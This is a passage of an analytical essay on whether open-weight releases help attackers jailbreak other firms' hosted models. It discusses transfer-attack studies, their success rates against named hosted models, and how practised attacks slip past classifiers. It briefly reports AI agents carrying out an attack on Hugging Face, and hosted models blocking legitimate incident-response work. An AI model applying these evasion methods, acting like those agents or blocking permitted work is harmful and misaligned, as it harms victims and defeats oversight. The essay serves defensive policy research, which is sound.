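The gap matters because it contains the newest abilities, which are probably also some of the most dangerous. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish without human help. AISI also recorded unusually large jumps in ability that month from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the next few months, only hosted models had abilities of this kind.

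In August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Kumari reports that it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in Google Chrome, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. An open model with its safeguards removed could now do a task that had previously required a hosted model. Meanwhile, hosted developers kept releasing stronger models, which could do new tasks that open models could not.

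A release by A can therefore affect B in two opposite ways. If A's model is the best open one so far, it raises K_o, and some misusers who would have attacked B's model no longer need to. It may also give those who still attack B's model a better surrogate or helper. If A's model is not the best open one, only the second effect applies. Ergo was weaker overall than a model already available, so it probably diverted few attackers from hosted models. The release that looks safest in a test of direct misuse may thus do the least to reduce attacks on hosted models.

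Open-weight models also don't fully substitute for hosted ones on tasks below K_o, because a model that can do a task may still often fail at it. GLM-5.3's 50 successes were only 12% of its attempts, and an attacker in a hurry might prefer a hosted model that succeeds more often. The operations that Anthropic reported disrupting between December 2025 and August 2026 show that people kept misusing hosted models while thousands of stripped models were free to download. Some of those people may have needed Claude's greater ability, and others may just have found it convenient.

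In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) expect attackers to lose interest in older open models as better closed ones appear. They find this reassuring because the closed models come with more monitoring and stricter safeguards. It is less reassuring for the developers hosting those models, since their models become the more attractive targets.

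Someone who can't pass Anthropic's verification for Claude Mythos 5.2 can't jailbreak it, no matter how carefully they prepared the attack. If hosted developers put their most dangerous abilities behind such checks, an open-weight model loses much of its value as a surrogate for developing jailbreaks.

### A surrogate lacks most of the safeguards

A downloaded model lacks other safeguards besides identity checks. An attacker who practises on A's model is practising mainly against refusal training, so a classifier they have never seen may still detect the jailbreak when they try it on B's model.

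To succeed, an attempt must get past B's refusal training and then past B's other safeguards. Practising on a surrogate mainly helps with the first step. If, to use invented figures, a surrogate raises the chance of passing the first step from 20% to 60%, and the chance of then passing the second stays at 5%, the overall chance of success rises from 1% to 3%. The other 97% of attempts still fail, and the attacker could lose an account each time.

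The reply is that a persistent attacker cares about the cost of a success, and the same figures look different from that angle. On average it takes 1 ÷ (r × k) attempts to succeed once. If each attempt costs $20, including the occasional lost account:

| Chance of passing B's other safeguards (k) | Cost of a success without the surrogate | Cost with it | Surrogate uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (B has none) | $100 | $33 | $67 |
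| 5% | $2,000 | $667 | $1,333 |
| 0.5% | $20,000 | $6,667 | $13,333 |

B's extra safeguards make every attack more expensive, but they also increase the amount that a surrogate saves. For example, an attacker who values a success at $1,000 would attack B with or without a surrogate if B had no extra safeguards. When k is 5%, they would attack only with a surrogate. When k is 0.5%, they would give up either way, so the sceptic is right about this attacker in that case.

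The calculation assumes that k is the same for all jailbreaks, which may overstate how useful the surrogate is. The strings that a white-box search produces can look very odd, and a classifier might catch them more easily than a well-written lie. The calculation also assumes that every attempt is equally difficult, but B could make each new account harder to open than the last. On the other hand, an attacker who splits a project into innocent-looking questions, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, gives the classifiers much less to detect.

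A sceptic might argue that anyone can break a hosted model by asking cleverly, or that its defences make rehearsal on an open model useless. These claims can't both be true of the same hosted model, but they can hold for different developers. Eiras and colleagues note that some companies have released closed models with poor safeguards or none. An attacker doesn't need to practise on an open model to misuse those. The developers most exposed to other companies' releases are probably those whose safeguards make direct attacks difficult but can't stop an attacker who has practised.

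## The case that hosted developers should bear the cost

Someone can accept that A's release makes B's model easier to attack and still deny that A owes B anything. They might say that the weakness was already in B's product, that B can prevent the attacks more easily than A can, and that open releases help B as well as hurt it.

### A weakness that was already there

If a jailbreak developed on A's model works on B's, then B's model was already vulnerable to it before A published anything. The release only made the jailbreak easier to find. Many people in software security think it is safer to expose flaws than to hope nobody notices them, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the open letter of 24 July 2026, applies this view to AI. The signatories, who numbered 77 by 27 July according to PPC Land, wrote that open-source software had shown that transparency can be more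 secure than obscurity. They also warned that closed models can be breached or misused, but they did not discuss attacks developed on an open model and then used on a closed one.

Exposing a flaw reduces harm when somebody then fixes it. Let λ be the number of successful attacks a month that use the weakness, h the average harm from each, and T the number of months until B repairs the weakness or retires the model:

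total harm = λ × h × T

Suppose h is $10,000 and A's release raises λ from 2 to 6. If the release also prompts B to repair the weakness after 3 months instead of 12, total harm falls from $240,000 to $180,000. If B has no repair available and retires the model after 12 months either way, total harm rises from $240,000 to $720,000. The weakness existed before the release in both cases, so its prior existence doesn't determine whether the release did damage.

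Jailbreaks seem closer to the case without a repair, since blocking one may leave related ones working. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who jailbroke Kimi 2.6, wrote that attackers need only one way in while safeguards must "defend against all possible permutations", according to CBS News. B does have some defences. *Public Safety*, a chapter of the US agency NTIA's 2024 report on open models, notes that hosted developers can moderate what users send, but adds that researchers have a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work. Attackers might have found the same weakness two months later without A's help, in which case only the attacks in those two months count against A.

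A release also differs from the usual way of exposing a software flaw. A researcher who reports a flaw tells the company what it is, often before telling the public. When A publishes its weights, nobody tells B what its own model's flaws are, and attackers who find a jailbreak have a strong reason to keep it secret. The release gives attackers weights they lacked, which they can search for jailbreaks that work on B's model. B could search A's model too, but that is a worse way to find them than searching its own model directly, which it could already do.

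*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) discusses Bryant v. Lefever, in which judges used similar reasoning about a smoking chimney. A man built a higher wall and stacked timber on his roof, which made the smoke from his neighbour's fires blow back into the neighbour's house. The appeal judges held that the neighbour had caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires so near the wall. Coase replied that both men had caused it, since the smoke would have gone away without the wall or without the fires. The judges' answer holds only if the man had a right to build the wall, as they decided he did. Similarly, a transferred jailbreak is B's fault alone only if A had a right to publish whatever the consequences, which is the point in dispute.

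### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economist Ronald Coase argued that when one business harms another, we should ask which loss would be more serious, not just how to restrain the business doing the harm, because restraining it harms that business. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor next door. Silencing the machinery would help the doctor but reduce the confectioner's output. Likewise, stopping a developer from releasing an open-weight model would protect a hosted developer but harm the first developer and everyone who would have used its model.

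Coase then argued that if bargaining were free, the outcome would be the same whoever the law held liable. In his example, a rancher's third steer would destroy $3 of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher must pay for damage, the steer costs him $3. If he needn't pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep it, and he loses that money by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. By the same reasoning, if A had no duty to B, the hosted developers could pay A to withhold its weights whenever this was worth more to them than publication was worth to A and its users.

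But Coase went on to say that bargaining usually costs money, because people have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. B would have to negotiate with every company that might publish a useful surrogate, several of them in China. Money paid to one would be wasted if another published a similar model a week later. Each hosted developer would also prefer that the others paid, and the future victims of misuse can't take part because nobody knows who they are. So it matters which company the rules hold responsible.

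Coase wanted economists to compare how markets, firms, regulation and doing nothing work in practice; he did not conclude that the victim should pay. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* notes that economists took more interest in the early sections of his article than in the later ones, where he drops the assumption that bargaining costs nothing.

Lawyers and economists often propose putting the cost on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. According to *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007), American courts that use the idea usually cite Guido Calabresi, a judge and legal scholar. Georgia State University's *Torts Handout* illustrates it with a case in which sparks from a train burned a company's flax. In the handout's hypothetical figures, a smoke screen would have cost the railway $150, leaving a clear strip of land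 would have cost the flax company $50, and the expected loss was $75. The efficient solution is for the flax company to leave the strip, even though the sparks came from the train.

A and B each have several ways to reduce the harm:

| Who acts | Measure | Effect on attacks practised on A's model | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Classifiers | Block some of them, along with attacks from other sources | They also block legitimate work |
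| B | Identity checks and bans | Make failed attempts expensive | Abusers may open new accounts |
| B | Repairs | Stop jailbreaks that B knows about | Related jailbreaks may still work |
| A | Testing before release | Shows how well attacks transfer to hosted models | Prevents nothing unless someone acts on the result |
| A | Warning | Gives hosted developers time to prepare | Helps only if they can use the information |
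| A | Delay | Gives them more time and postpones the attacks | Users wait, and a competitor may publish first |
| A | Withholding the weights | Removes this surrogate | Users lose the model, and attackers may have others |

B has one large advantage, which is that it needs classifiers and account checks anyway, and these work whichever surrogate an attacker used. A's advantage is that it can act once for every hosted developer, whereas each of them has to pay for its own defences. A would need B's cooperation for some of this, because a company that tests jailbreaks on B's service without permission looks the same as an attacker.

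Two prominent proposals would require developers to test open models before release. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a company should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it plans to publish the weights. He answers the objection that users will remove the safeguards by saying that people can remove them from closed models too. He also thinks the government could restrict a model that failed its review by acting against the sites that distribute it and the cloud companies that run it. In Anthropic's reply to the open letter, Dario Amodei asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Neither proposal includes testing whether attacks transfer to other companies' models, but a developer already required to run the other tests could add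 this one at fairly little extra expense.

Suppose, using invented figures, that A's release would lead to $5 million of harm from misuse of B's model if neither company did anything. Withholding the weights would prevent all of that harm but cost A and its users $7 million. Better classifiers would cost B $1.5 million and leave $1 million of harm, for a total of $2.5 million. If A also spent $200,000 on testing and early warning, and that helped B cut the remaining harm to $400,000, the total would be $2.1 million. The cheapest of these options is for B to do most of the work and A to do a little.

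The answer would change if ten hosted developers were in B's position, because their classifiers and the remaining misuse would cost $25 million, much more than withholding the weights. If attackers could use another open model just as well, withholding the weights would achieve nothing. The answer also depends on how well B's classifiers stop attackers who have practised, and on how much a warning would help B.

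The concept of a single least-cost avoider only partly fits this situation. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa reserve it for accidents in which one party's care makes the other's unnecessary, as when two cars are about to collide and either could turn away. A's withholding its weights and B's improving its classifiers are roughly like this, because B needs no extra defence against weights that A never publishes. But A's warning and B's repair work together, because B can prepare sooner if warned, and the warning is useless if B does nothing. B's ability to defend itself cheaply is therefore a good argument against requiring A to withhold its weights, but not against requiring A to give notice.

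If A owes nothing, B pays for its extra defences, but most of the harm from misuse still falls on the victims, so B will probably spend too little on defence unless victims can sue it or a regulator makes it meet a standard. Anyone who wants B to bear the cost because it can prevent the harm most cheaply should therefore want B to be liable to those victims. If A had to pay for everything instead, B would have less reason to defend its own model.

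Liability may work badly even if a court tries to find the least-cost avoider. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that when the parties don't know each other's costs, neither can predict which of them a court will blame. If one takes precautions, an accident becomes less likely and the other's expected liability falls too. Each therefore relies partly on the other's precautions, and both take too few. A fine for breaking a rule of conduct avoids this problem, because the offender pays whether or not an accident follows. They acknowledge that this result assumes an ideal regulator, and their model suits strangers better than large companies that can talk to each other. Still, a rule requiring A to give notice would have a practical advantage. B can rarely prove where an attacker developed a jailbreak, but a regulator could check compliance without tracing any attack.

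### Whether other developers gain on balance

B may also learn from open models how to improve its own safeguards. NTIA (2024) expects outside auditors to find weaknesses in published models that other developers can then avoid in future models. It also says that Meta's Llama 2 enabled research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Llama 2 therefore helped outsiders study a technique that OpenAI, a hosted developer, had introduced. NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict the ones then available.

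The cross-firm cost already allows for such benefits, because it adds up changes in harm and in defence spending, and these can be negative. If what B learns from A's release reduces B's harm and defence spending by more than attackers increase them, the cross-firm cost is negative. The same release could hurt B at first and help it later. Attackers can start work on the day of the release, while researchers may need months to develop a defence, and B may need longer to build it into a model. But a good defence can protect many companies for years, whereas a jailbreak may stop working as soon as B notices it.

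The abundance of open models weakens both this argument and the case against A. If attackers gain little from one more surrogate because they already have plenty, researchers presumably gain little from one more model to study. A release that differs from earlier ones might help both groups more.

The open letter says that people who examine open models can also develop safeguards, some of which might work on hosted models too. Its other claims about security are not specifically about hosted developers. It says that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure for the whole economy. The signatories also concede that a developer loses control of its weights after releasing them.

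Amodei disputed the letter's claim about safeguards. He also doubted that wide access to AI favours defenders, because a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years. But that example, like much of the letter, is about society's defences rather than the safeguards on Claude, and neither side gives any figures.

Two of the three leading hosted developers evidently think open models do more good than harm. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI both signed the letter, and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in July that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). This is weak evidence about safeguards, because both companies publish some weights themselves and were responding to a possible ban on Chinese models, which one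 can oppose for many reasons.

The best-documented benefit of open weights comes from the response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company's investigators had to review a log of more than 17,000 events, including real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines after hosted models had blocked the work, and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies made contact.

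Open weights helped a victim here, but they didn't make any hosted model harder to jailbreak. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hosted developers could also have provided much of that help. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, said that no frontier provider offered a verified way for incident responders to get past the safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Even if one had, investigators would have had to send the credentials to an outside company.

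Open models may still make strict safeguards easier to justify. If B's classifiers wrongly block an investigator who can use GLM-5.2 instead, the public loses less from B's caution. B still loses the customer, so the benefit goes mostly to other people.

Most benefits of open models go mainly to the people who use them, including the cheaper access, increased competition and control over one's own data that NTIA and the open letter mention. A hospital that saves money by running A's model on its own computers doesn't share the savings with B. Economists call a change Kaldor-Hicks efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. The Georgia State handout notes that this kind of efficiency does not require a just division of costs. A release can therefore be good for society and still leave B paying for defences it would not otherwise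 have needed.

However, B can't reasonably ask for compensation for everything it loses. If customers leave B because A's model is free, their savings match B's loss, and companies don't normally owe their rivals anything for competing with them. Extra misuse and extra defence spending are different because they hurt people or use up resources without a matching benefit to anyone except the criminals.

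Companies that publish some models and host others may partly compensate each other without any payment. If OpenAI's open models make Google's hosted ones slightly easier to attack, and Google's open models do the same to OpenAI's, the harms may roughly cancel out. Anthropic's Claude models are all hosted, so it can't be compensated this way. Of the three companies, only Anthropic didn't sign the letter, although Amodei gave other reasons.

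## How well attacks built on open models work on hosted ones

In 2026, at least four groups published tests of whether jailbreaks developed on a downloaded model also work on another company's hosted model. The attacks succeeded between 4% and 90% of the time, depending on the hosted model and how the group ran the test.

### The 2023 attack and its retests

Andy Zou and colleagues ran the 2023 experiment with Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2 that Seger and colleagues described, and published it as *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to find its strings of characters, and a string is "universal" if it works with many different requests. The paper gave later researchers a standard attack to compare theirs with and a standard list of harmful requests, AdvBench.

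Two groups have since tried GCG on newer hosted models. One of the two papers, *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), used GCG to find one universal string on Vicuna-7B and added it to every request in a shortened version of AdvBench. The string worked on 30% of the requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4% of those to Gemini 1.5 Flash, but on none of those to GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 2 Flash. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna itself, but there it could tailor the string to each request.

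*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested GCG attacks built on a newer surrogate, Alibaba's small reasoning model Qwen3-8B. The attacks worked 2.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. GCG had succeeded with only 21.3% of requests on Qwen3-8B itself, so there were few working attacks to transfer.

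One reason for these low rates is overfitting, meaning that an attack depends on quirks of the model it was made on. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by a different Lin (2025), reports that jailbreak prompts commonly overfit, which limits how well they transfer.

The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence about hosted models in 2026. If GCG were the best attack available, surrogates would be nearly useless against the newer models in these retests.

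### Newer attacks

Xu and colleagues' TAO-Attack improves GCG's search by steering the model away from answers that start helpfully and then turn into a refusal. Using the same surrogate, it raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 30% to 82%, but it still worked no more than 8% of the time on the three newer targets.

Lin and colleagues developed an attack called AGR, in which a program learns to reword requests based on how much weight an open model's calculations give to the harmful words. The attack succeeded with 96.0% of requests on the open model Qwen3-8B. The resulting prompts worked 64.0% of the time on o4-mini and 71.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are both hosted models.

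In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as a surrogate to search for invented conversations that make a harmful request look like a natural next step. They then sent the 40 highest-scoring attacks unchanged to five hosted models.

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write jailbreaks for many kinds of harm, then refined them using a surrogate model's gradient. They made two versions of each attack, and the rates below are averages of the two.

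| Study | Surrogate | Test set | Who or what scored the answers | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B-1.5 | Part of AdvBench | Text matching, then GPT-4 Turbo, then people | GPT-3.5 Turbo 82%, GPT-4 Turbo 8%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 6%, Gemini 2 Flash 4% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AdvBench | GPT-4, which the researchers checked against people on 100 answers | o4-mini 64.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71.3% |
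| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B | 40 attacks from 50 requests in HarmBench, another standard list | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-4o mini 90%, GPT-5 70%, Gemini 3 Flash 70%, Claude Opus 4.7 17.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 15% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 169 generated attacks | A model trained to judge safety | Claude Sonnet 4.5 20.8%, GPT-4.1 29.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.2% |

In these results, attacks developed entirely on open models got harmful answers from hosted models of three leading developers, which is enough to reject the claim that surrogates no longer work. However, the newest target in the table is Claude Opus 4.7, and all three developers have released stronger models since.

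The results for gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, also show that a release can harm other companies. The same 40 attacks worked exactly as well on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on OpenAI's GPT-5, though they did much worse on Anthropic's models.

Resemblance between models doesn't fully explain Wu and colleagues' results either. Their attacks came from a Qwen model but worked about as often on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (41.2%) as on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B (41.9%).

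### Why the rates differ

The method of attack matters a great deal. Lin and colleagues ran seven attacks from the same surrogate against the same two hosted models, with the same judge, so most other explanations drop out:

| Attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| AutoDAN | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| PAIR | 27.3% | 18.7% |
| ReNeLLM | 25.3% | 23.3% |
| H-CoT | 44.7% | 43.3% |
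| AutoRAN | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| AGR | 71.3% | 64.0% |

Conclusions about how well attacks transfer to hosted models depend on which attack is tested. GCG hardly transfers, but most AGR attacks do. PAIR, ReNeLLM, H-CoT and AutoRAN all rewrite the prompt in ordinary language and need only a model's written output, so an attacker could use them directly on a hosted model. They still transferred better than GCG, which needs gradients from the open model used to develop the attack. This weakens the idea that attackers need open weights mainly to see a model's internal calculations, and the chance to practise unobserved may be more useful to them.

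The age of the target model explains some of the differences in success rate within a study. TAO-Attack's string worked ten times as often on GPT-3.5 Turbo as on the newer GPT-4 Turbo, and the attacks from gpt-oss-120B worked more often on GPT-4o mini than on GPT-5. Age does not explain the differences between studies well, because the models that AGR broke most of the time are newer than those that TAO-Attack rarely broke.

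Attacks succeeded least often on Claude models in both studies that included them, although the studies used different surrogates and kinds of attack. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 refused 26 and 25 of the 40 attacks outright, while the OpenAI and Google models each refused between zero and four. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's training, but they reached all five models through the developers' public interfaces and couldn't tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or from a filter. Wu and colleagues, who found the same pattern, list filters, model size and training as possible causes and say their experiments can't separate them.

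Success also depends on which surrogate the attack was developed on. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also replayed attacks between four open-weight models, and found that attacks from the model that was hardest to break transferred best. Attacks developed on that model, gpt-oss-120B, worked between 46% and 72% of the time on the other three. Attacks on gpt-oss-120B worked 24% of the time when developed on the smaller gpt-oss-20B, 6% when developed on Llama 3.1 70B and 2% when developed on Qwen3-8B. If this holds generally, a developer that trains its open-weight model to refuse more firmly also makes it a more useful surrogate for attackers. Four models are too few to be sure, and AGR did well with a surrogate of only 8 billion parameters.

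An attack's success on the surrogate doesn't reliably predict its success on other models. Wu and colleagues tested two versions of each attack, and the version that did better on the surrogate did worse on every hosted model. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it worked 16.1% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the other version. An attacker who keeps only the jailbreaks that work best on the surrogate may discard some that would have worked on hosted models.

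#### What counts as a success

The studies also calculate their rates differently. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues started with 50 requests but report success as a share of the 40 attacks that had already worked on the surrogate. The transfer rate used here counts every request tried, which lowers their rate on GPT-5 from 70% (28 successes) to at most 56%, and on Claude Opus 4.7 from 17.5% to at most 14%. Both rates could be lower still, because some of the 40 attacks may be for the same request. Their main results show full success on only 36 of the 50 requests. Lin and colleagues' percentages appear to be shares of all the requests, in which case they need no correction.

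Xu and colleagues' test was harder than the others because a single string had to work for every request, with one attempt at each. A real attacker could use a different string for each request and make several attempts.

All four studies used AI models to score some or all of the answers. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as a success. A 4 means the answer is nearly complete and a competent person could act on it after a little more research. If only a 5 counts, the success rate drops from 70% to 17.5% on GPT-5 and from 17.5% to 7.5% on Claude Opus 4.7. A nearly complete answer may be enough to run a scam, but it may leave out a part that is essential to making a nerve agent.

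The researchers used the surrogate, gpt-oss-120B, as the judge too. The search kept attacks that this judge scored highly, and the same judge then scored the hosted models' answers. Some attacks may therefore have succeeded because they draw out the sort of text gpt-oss-120B overrates. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may be biased and leave human checks for later work. The ranking of the hosted models is probably more reliable than their measured attack success rates, since the same judge scored all of them.

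Wu and colleagues' judge estimated whether an answer was unsafe, not whether it would help anyone. A second judge gave similar results on the surrogate, but it measured the same thing. Lin and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, more thoroughly by having three people label 100 answers as harmful or not. GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 96. Xu and colleagues had people confirm the successes, which makes their scoring the strictest of the four and may partly explain why their rates on the newer models are so low.

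#### The safeguards around the model

Researchers who send a hosted model a few dozen prompts encounter any filters the developer applies to such traffic, but they barely test the developer's ability to detect a pattern of misuse over weeks.

When Lin and colleagues put Llama-Guard-3, Meta's safety classifier, in front of Qwen3-8B, AGR's success rate fell from 96.0% to 71.6%. In the earlier calculation, k, the chance of getting past B's other safeguards, would then be about 75%. That is far higher than the 5% and 0.5% in the invented example, and would make the classifier a modest obstacle. But Llama-Guard-3 is a general-purpose filter that anyone can download, and a hosted developer's own classifier may be much stricter.

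A filter that looks for improbable text had no effect on AGR, because AGR's prompts read like ordinary language. The earlier suggestion that odd-looking strings might expose a practised attacker therefore applies to GCG but not to this newer kind of attack.

### Requests that an open model can already answer

The test requests are also a problem, because a misuser has a strong reason to attack a hosted model only when the task is beyond the best open-weight one. All 40 of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' attacks had already drawn an answer from gpt-oss-120B that the judge rated fully harmful, so anyone who could carry them out did not need another answer from GPT-5. The same is true of the prompts Lin and colleagues reused, which had already succeeded on Qwen3-8B, a model that can run on a good home computer.

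The hosted model's answer might still be better, because a stronger model may make fewer mistakes and an automatic judge may give the top score even to a vague or mistaken answer. But none of these rates comes from tasks chosen because hosted models can do them and open ones can't. Only 10 of the 50 HarmBench requests concerned chemical or biological harm, and 14 concerned cybercrime. The others included misinformation and harassment, for which an attacker rarely needs a frontier model.

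Attacks could transfer better or worse on the harder tasks. Developers probably guard their models' most dangerous abilities more closely than their ability to write an insulting message, which would lower the transfer rate. But the open model used to build the attack only has to stop refusing, since the hosted model can supply the skill the task requires. A test could check this by counting an attack as ready for transfer when the open model attempts the task, however badly, and then scoring the quality of only the hosted model's answer.

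### A transfer rate is not a surrogate uplift

Even if researchers measured the transfer rate perfectly, they would still not know the surrogate uplift, because that depends on what the same attacker could have achieved without the surrogate.

Let t be the transfer rate, s the cost of developing one attack on the surrogate, and v the cost of trying it on the hosted model, including the risk of losing the account. If attempts are independent, a success by way of the surrogate costs on average

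c_s = (s + v) ÷ t

A transfer test measures t and may give some idea of s, but it leaves c_d, the cost of a successful direct attack, unknown. Here are two hosted models with invented figures, where s is $10 and v is $20:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate | 70% | 15% |
| Cost of a success with a surrogate | $43 | $200 |
| Cost of a success by direct attack | $45 | $2,000 |
| Surrogate uplift | $2 | $1,800 |

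Attacks built on open models work on model P much more often than on model Q, but they save P's attackers almost no effort because P is easily broken by direct attacks. Model Q resists transferred attacks well and direct attacks even better, so its developer has more to lose when another developer releases open weights.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash may be like model P. According to Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, another 2026 paper reports that an attack called Jargon succeeded at least 90% of the time when used directly on both models. That is more than the 70% that transferred from gpt-oss-120B. The two papers may have used different requests, judges and amounts of effort, so the 20-point difference is imprecise, but it is still a good reason not to treat the 70% as damage done by gpt-oss-120B.

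The low rates on Claude are similarly hard to interpret. They might mean that open weights are of little use against Claude. But if attacking Claude directly takes a lot of resources, a surrogate whose attacks work one time in six could still be worth using.

### An experiment with equal budgets

Researchers could measure the uplift directly by comparing attackers who have open weights with equally skilled attackers who don't. They could recruit experienced testers and assign them at random to two groups. Each group would get the same working time and budget, and would try to make the same hosted model fulfil the same forbidden requests. One group could download any open-weight model, while the other could use any tools, including other companies' hosted models, as long as they didn't download weights. Graders who didn't know which group had obtained an answer would decide whether it was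 good enough.

If each group spends the same budget,

surrogate uplift = budget ÷ successes without weights − budget ÷ successes with weights

For instance, suppose each group spends $50,000, and the group without weights succeeds 10 times while the group with them succeeds 25 times. A success then costs $5,000 without weights and $2,000 with them, so the uplift is $3,000 per success.

Several details would decide whether the answer meant anything:

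- **The safeguards.** The hosted model should run with its classifiers, monitoring and bans switched on. The groups should pay for replacement accounts out of their budgets, since avoiding bans may be the main thing a surrogate is good for.
- **The requests.** They should be tasks that the hosted model can do and the best open-weight model can't. Researchers could use harmless stand-ins that the developer has agreed to treat as forbidden, so that nobody has to produce real instructions for a weapon.
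- **The size of the budget.** With too much money both groups would succeed at everything, and with too little neither would succeed at anything. In Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' search, Qwen3-8B gave way on every request within 10 attempts. Gpt-oss-120B gave way on 40% of requests within 10 attempts, 74% within 50 and 90% within 100. The experiment should therefore compare the groups at several budgets.
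- **Preparation.** Lin and colleagues report that AGR needs only 10.8 seconds for each successful attack on Qwen3-8B, compared with 24.8 for AutoRAN. But training the program behind AGR took about 15 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. If the 10.8 seconds leave out that training, as seems likely, an attacker would need nearly 4,000 successes before the time saved made up for it.

A third group that could use open-weight models to write and grade attacks, but not as practice targets, would help to separate these two uses of open weights. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used open-weight models in both ways, with Qwen3-8B writing the attacks and gpt-oss-120B serving as judge and surrogate target. If the third group did as well as the one with full access, the advantage would come from having a model that doesn't refuse to help, and tests of transfer wouldn't measure it.

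Researchers could run a cheaper version with programs in place of people. They would run an attack program on a surrogate and then on the hosted model, and compare the results with those from running the same program on the hosted model alone. This would remove differences in skill and make the experiment easy to repeat on each new model, but it would miss ways a person might combine work on the surrogate with work on the hosted model.

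The hosted model's developer would have to agree to either version, because otherwise it would rightly treat the testers as attackers. It could also count the attempts its monitoring detected. It might not want to publish the result, so an outside body such as AISI might be better placed to run the experiment.

### The nearest results so far

The 2026 studies mainly compare attacks with each other, but some of their results come fairly close to comparing attackers. Wu and colleagues tested the same starting prompts on several open-weight models before and after refining them on the surrogate. They also refined them separately on each target's own weights. The second and third columns of figures are again averages of their two versions:

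| Target | Starting prompts | Refined on the surrogate | Refined on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Gemma-3-9B | 15.7% | 43.9% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 41.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 44.4% | 42.5% |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 60.6% | 63.4% |

Work on the surrogate raised the success rate by 20 to 28 percentage points. For three of the six targets, it was about as effective as work on the target's own weights. So a surrogate can be a good substitute for weights the attacker doesn't have, at least when both models are small and open.

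The comparison still gives the two attackers unequal budgets. In the "before" column, the attacker stops, while a real attacker without weights would spend the rest of the budget rewording the prompts and trying again, so the gain looks too large. However, a specially trained open-weight model wrote the starting prompts, and an attacker with no weights might have begun with worse ones. All six targets are open-weight models, which lack the outer safeguards of a hosted service.

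Lin and colleagues come closer to an equal-budget comparison, but only on the surrogate, Qwen3-8B. They trained their rewording program on it three times, with the same training budget but different feedback. When the program could see the model's internal calculations, it succeeded with 96% of requests and needed an average of 1.71 rounds of rewording. When it saw only GPT-4's rating of each answer, it succeeded with 88% and needed 2.45 rounds. When it learned only whether each attempt had worked, it succeeded with 82% and needed 3.10 rounds.

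An attacker can get the last two kinds of feedback from a hosted model, and access to the model's internals added only 8 points to what ratings alone could achieve. This suggests that internal access is useful but far from essential. However, the training took 6,000 steps, and the program sent the model another jailbreak attempt at each one. Doing this on a hosted service would mean sending thousands of harmful requests through accounts that the developer monitors.

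The number of attempts a hosted model's developer can see may matter more than the success rate. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts per request on gpt-oss-120B, then made one attempt per request on each hosted model. At the rates they report, an attacker would need an average of 1.4 visible attempts per success on GPT-5 and 5.7 on Claude Opus 4.7, if every new attack had the same chance of working.

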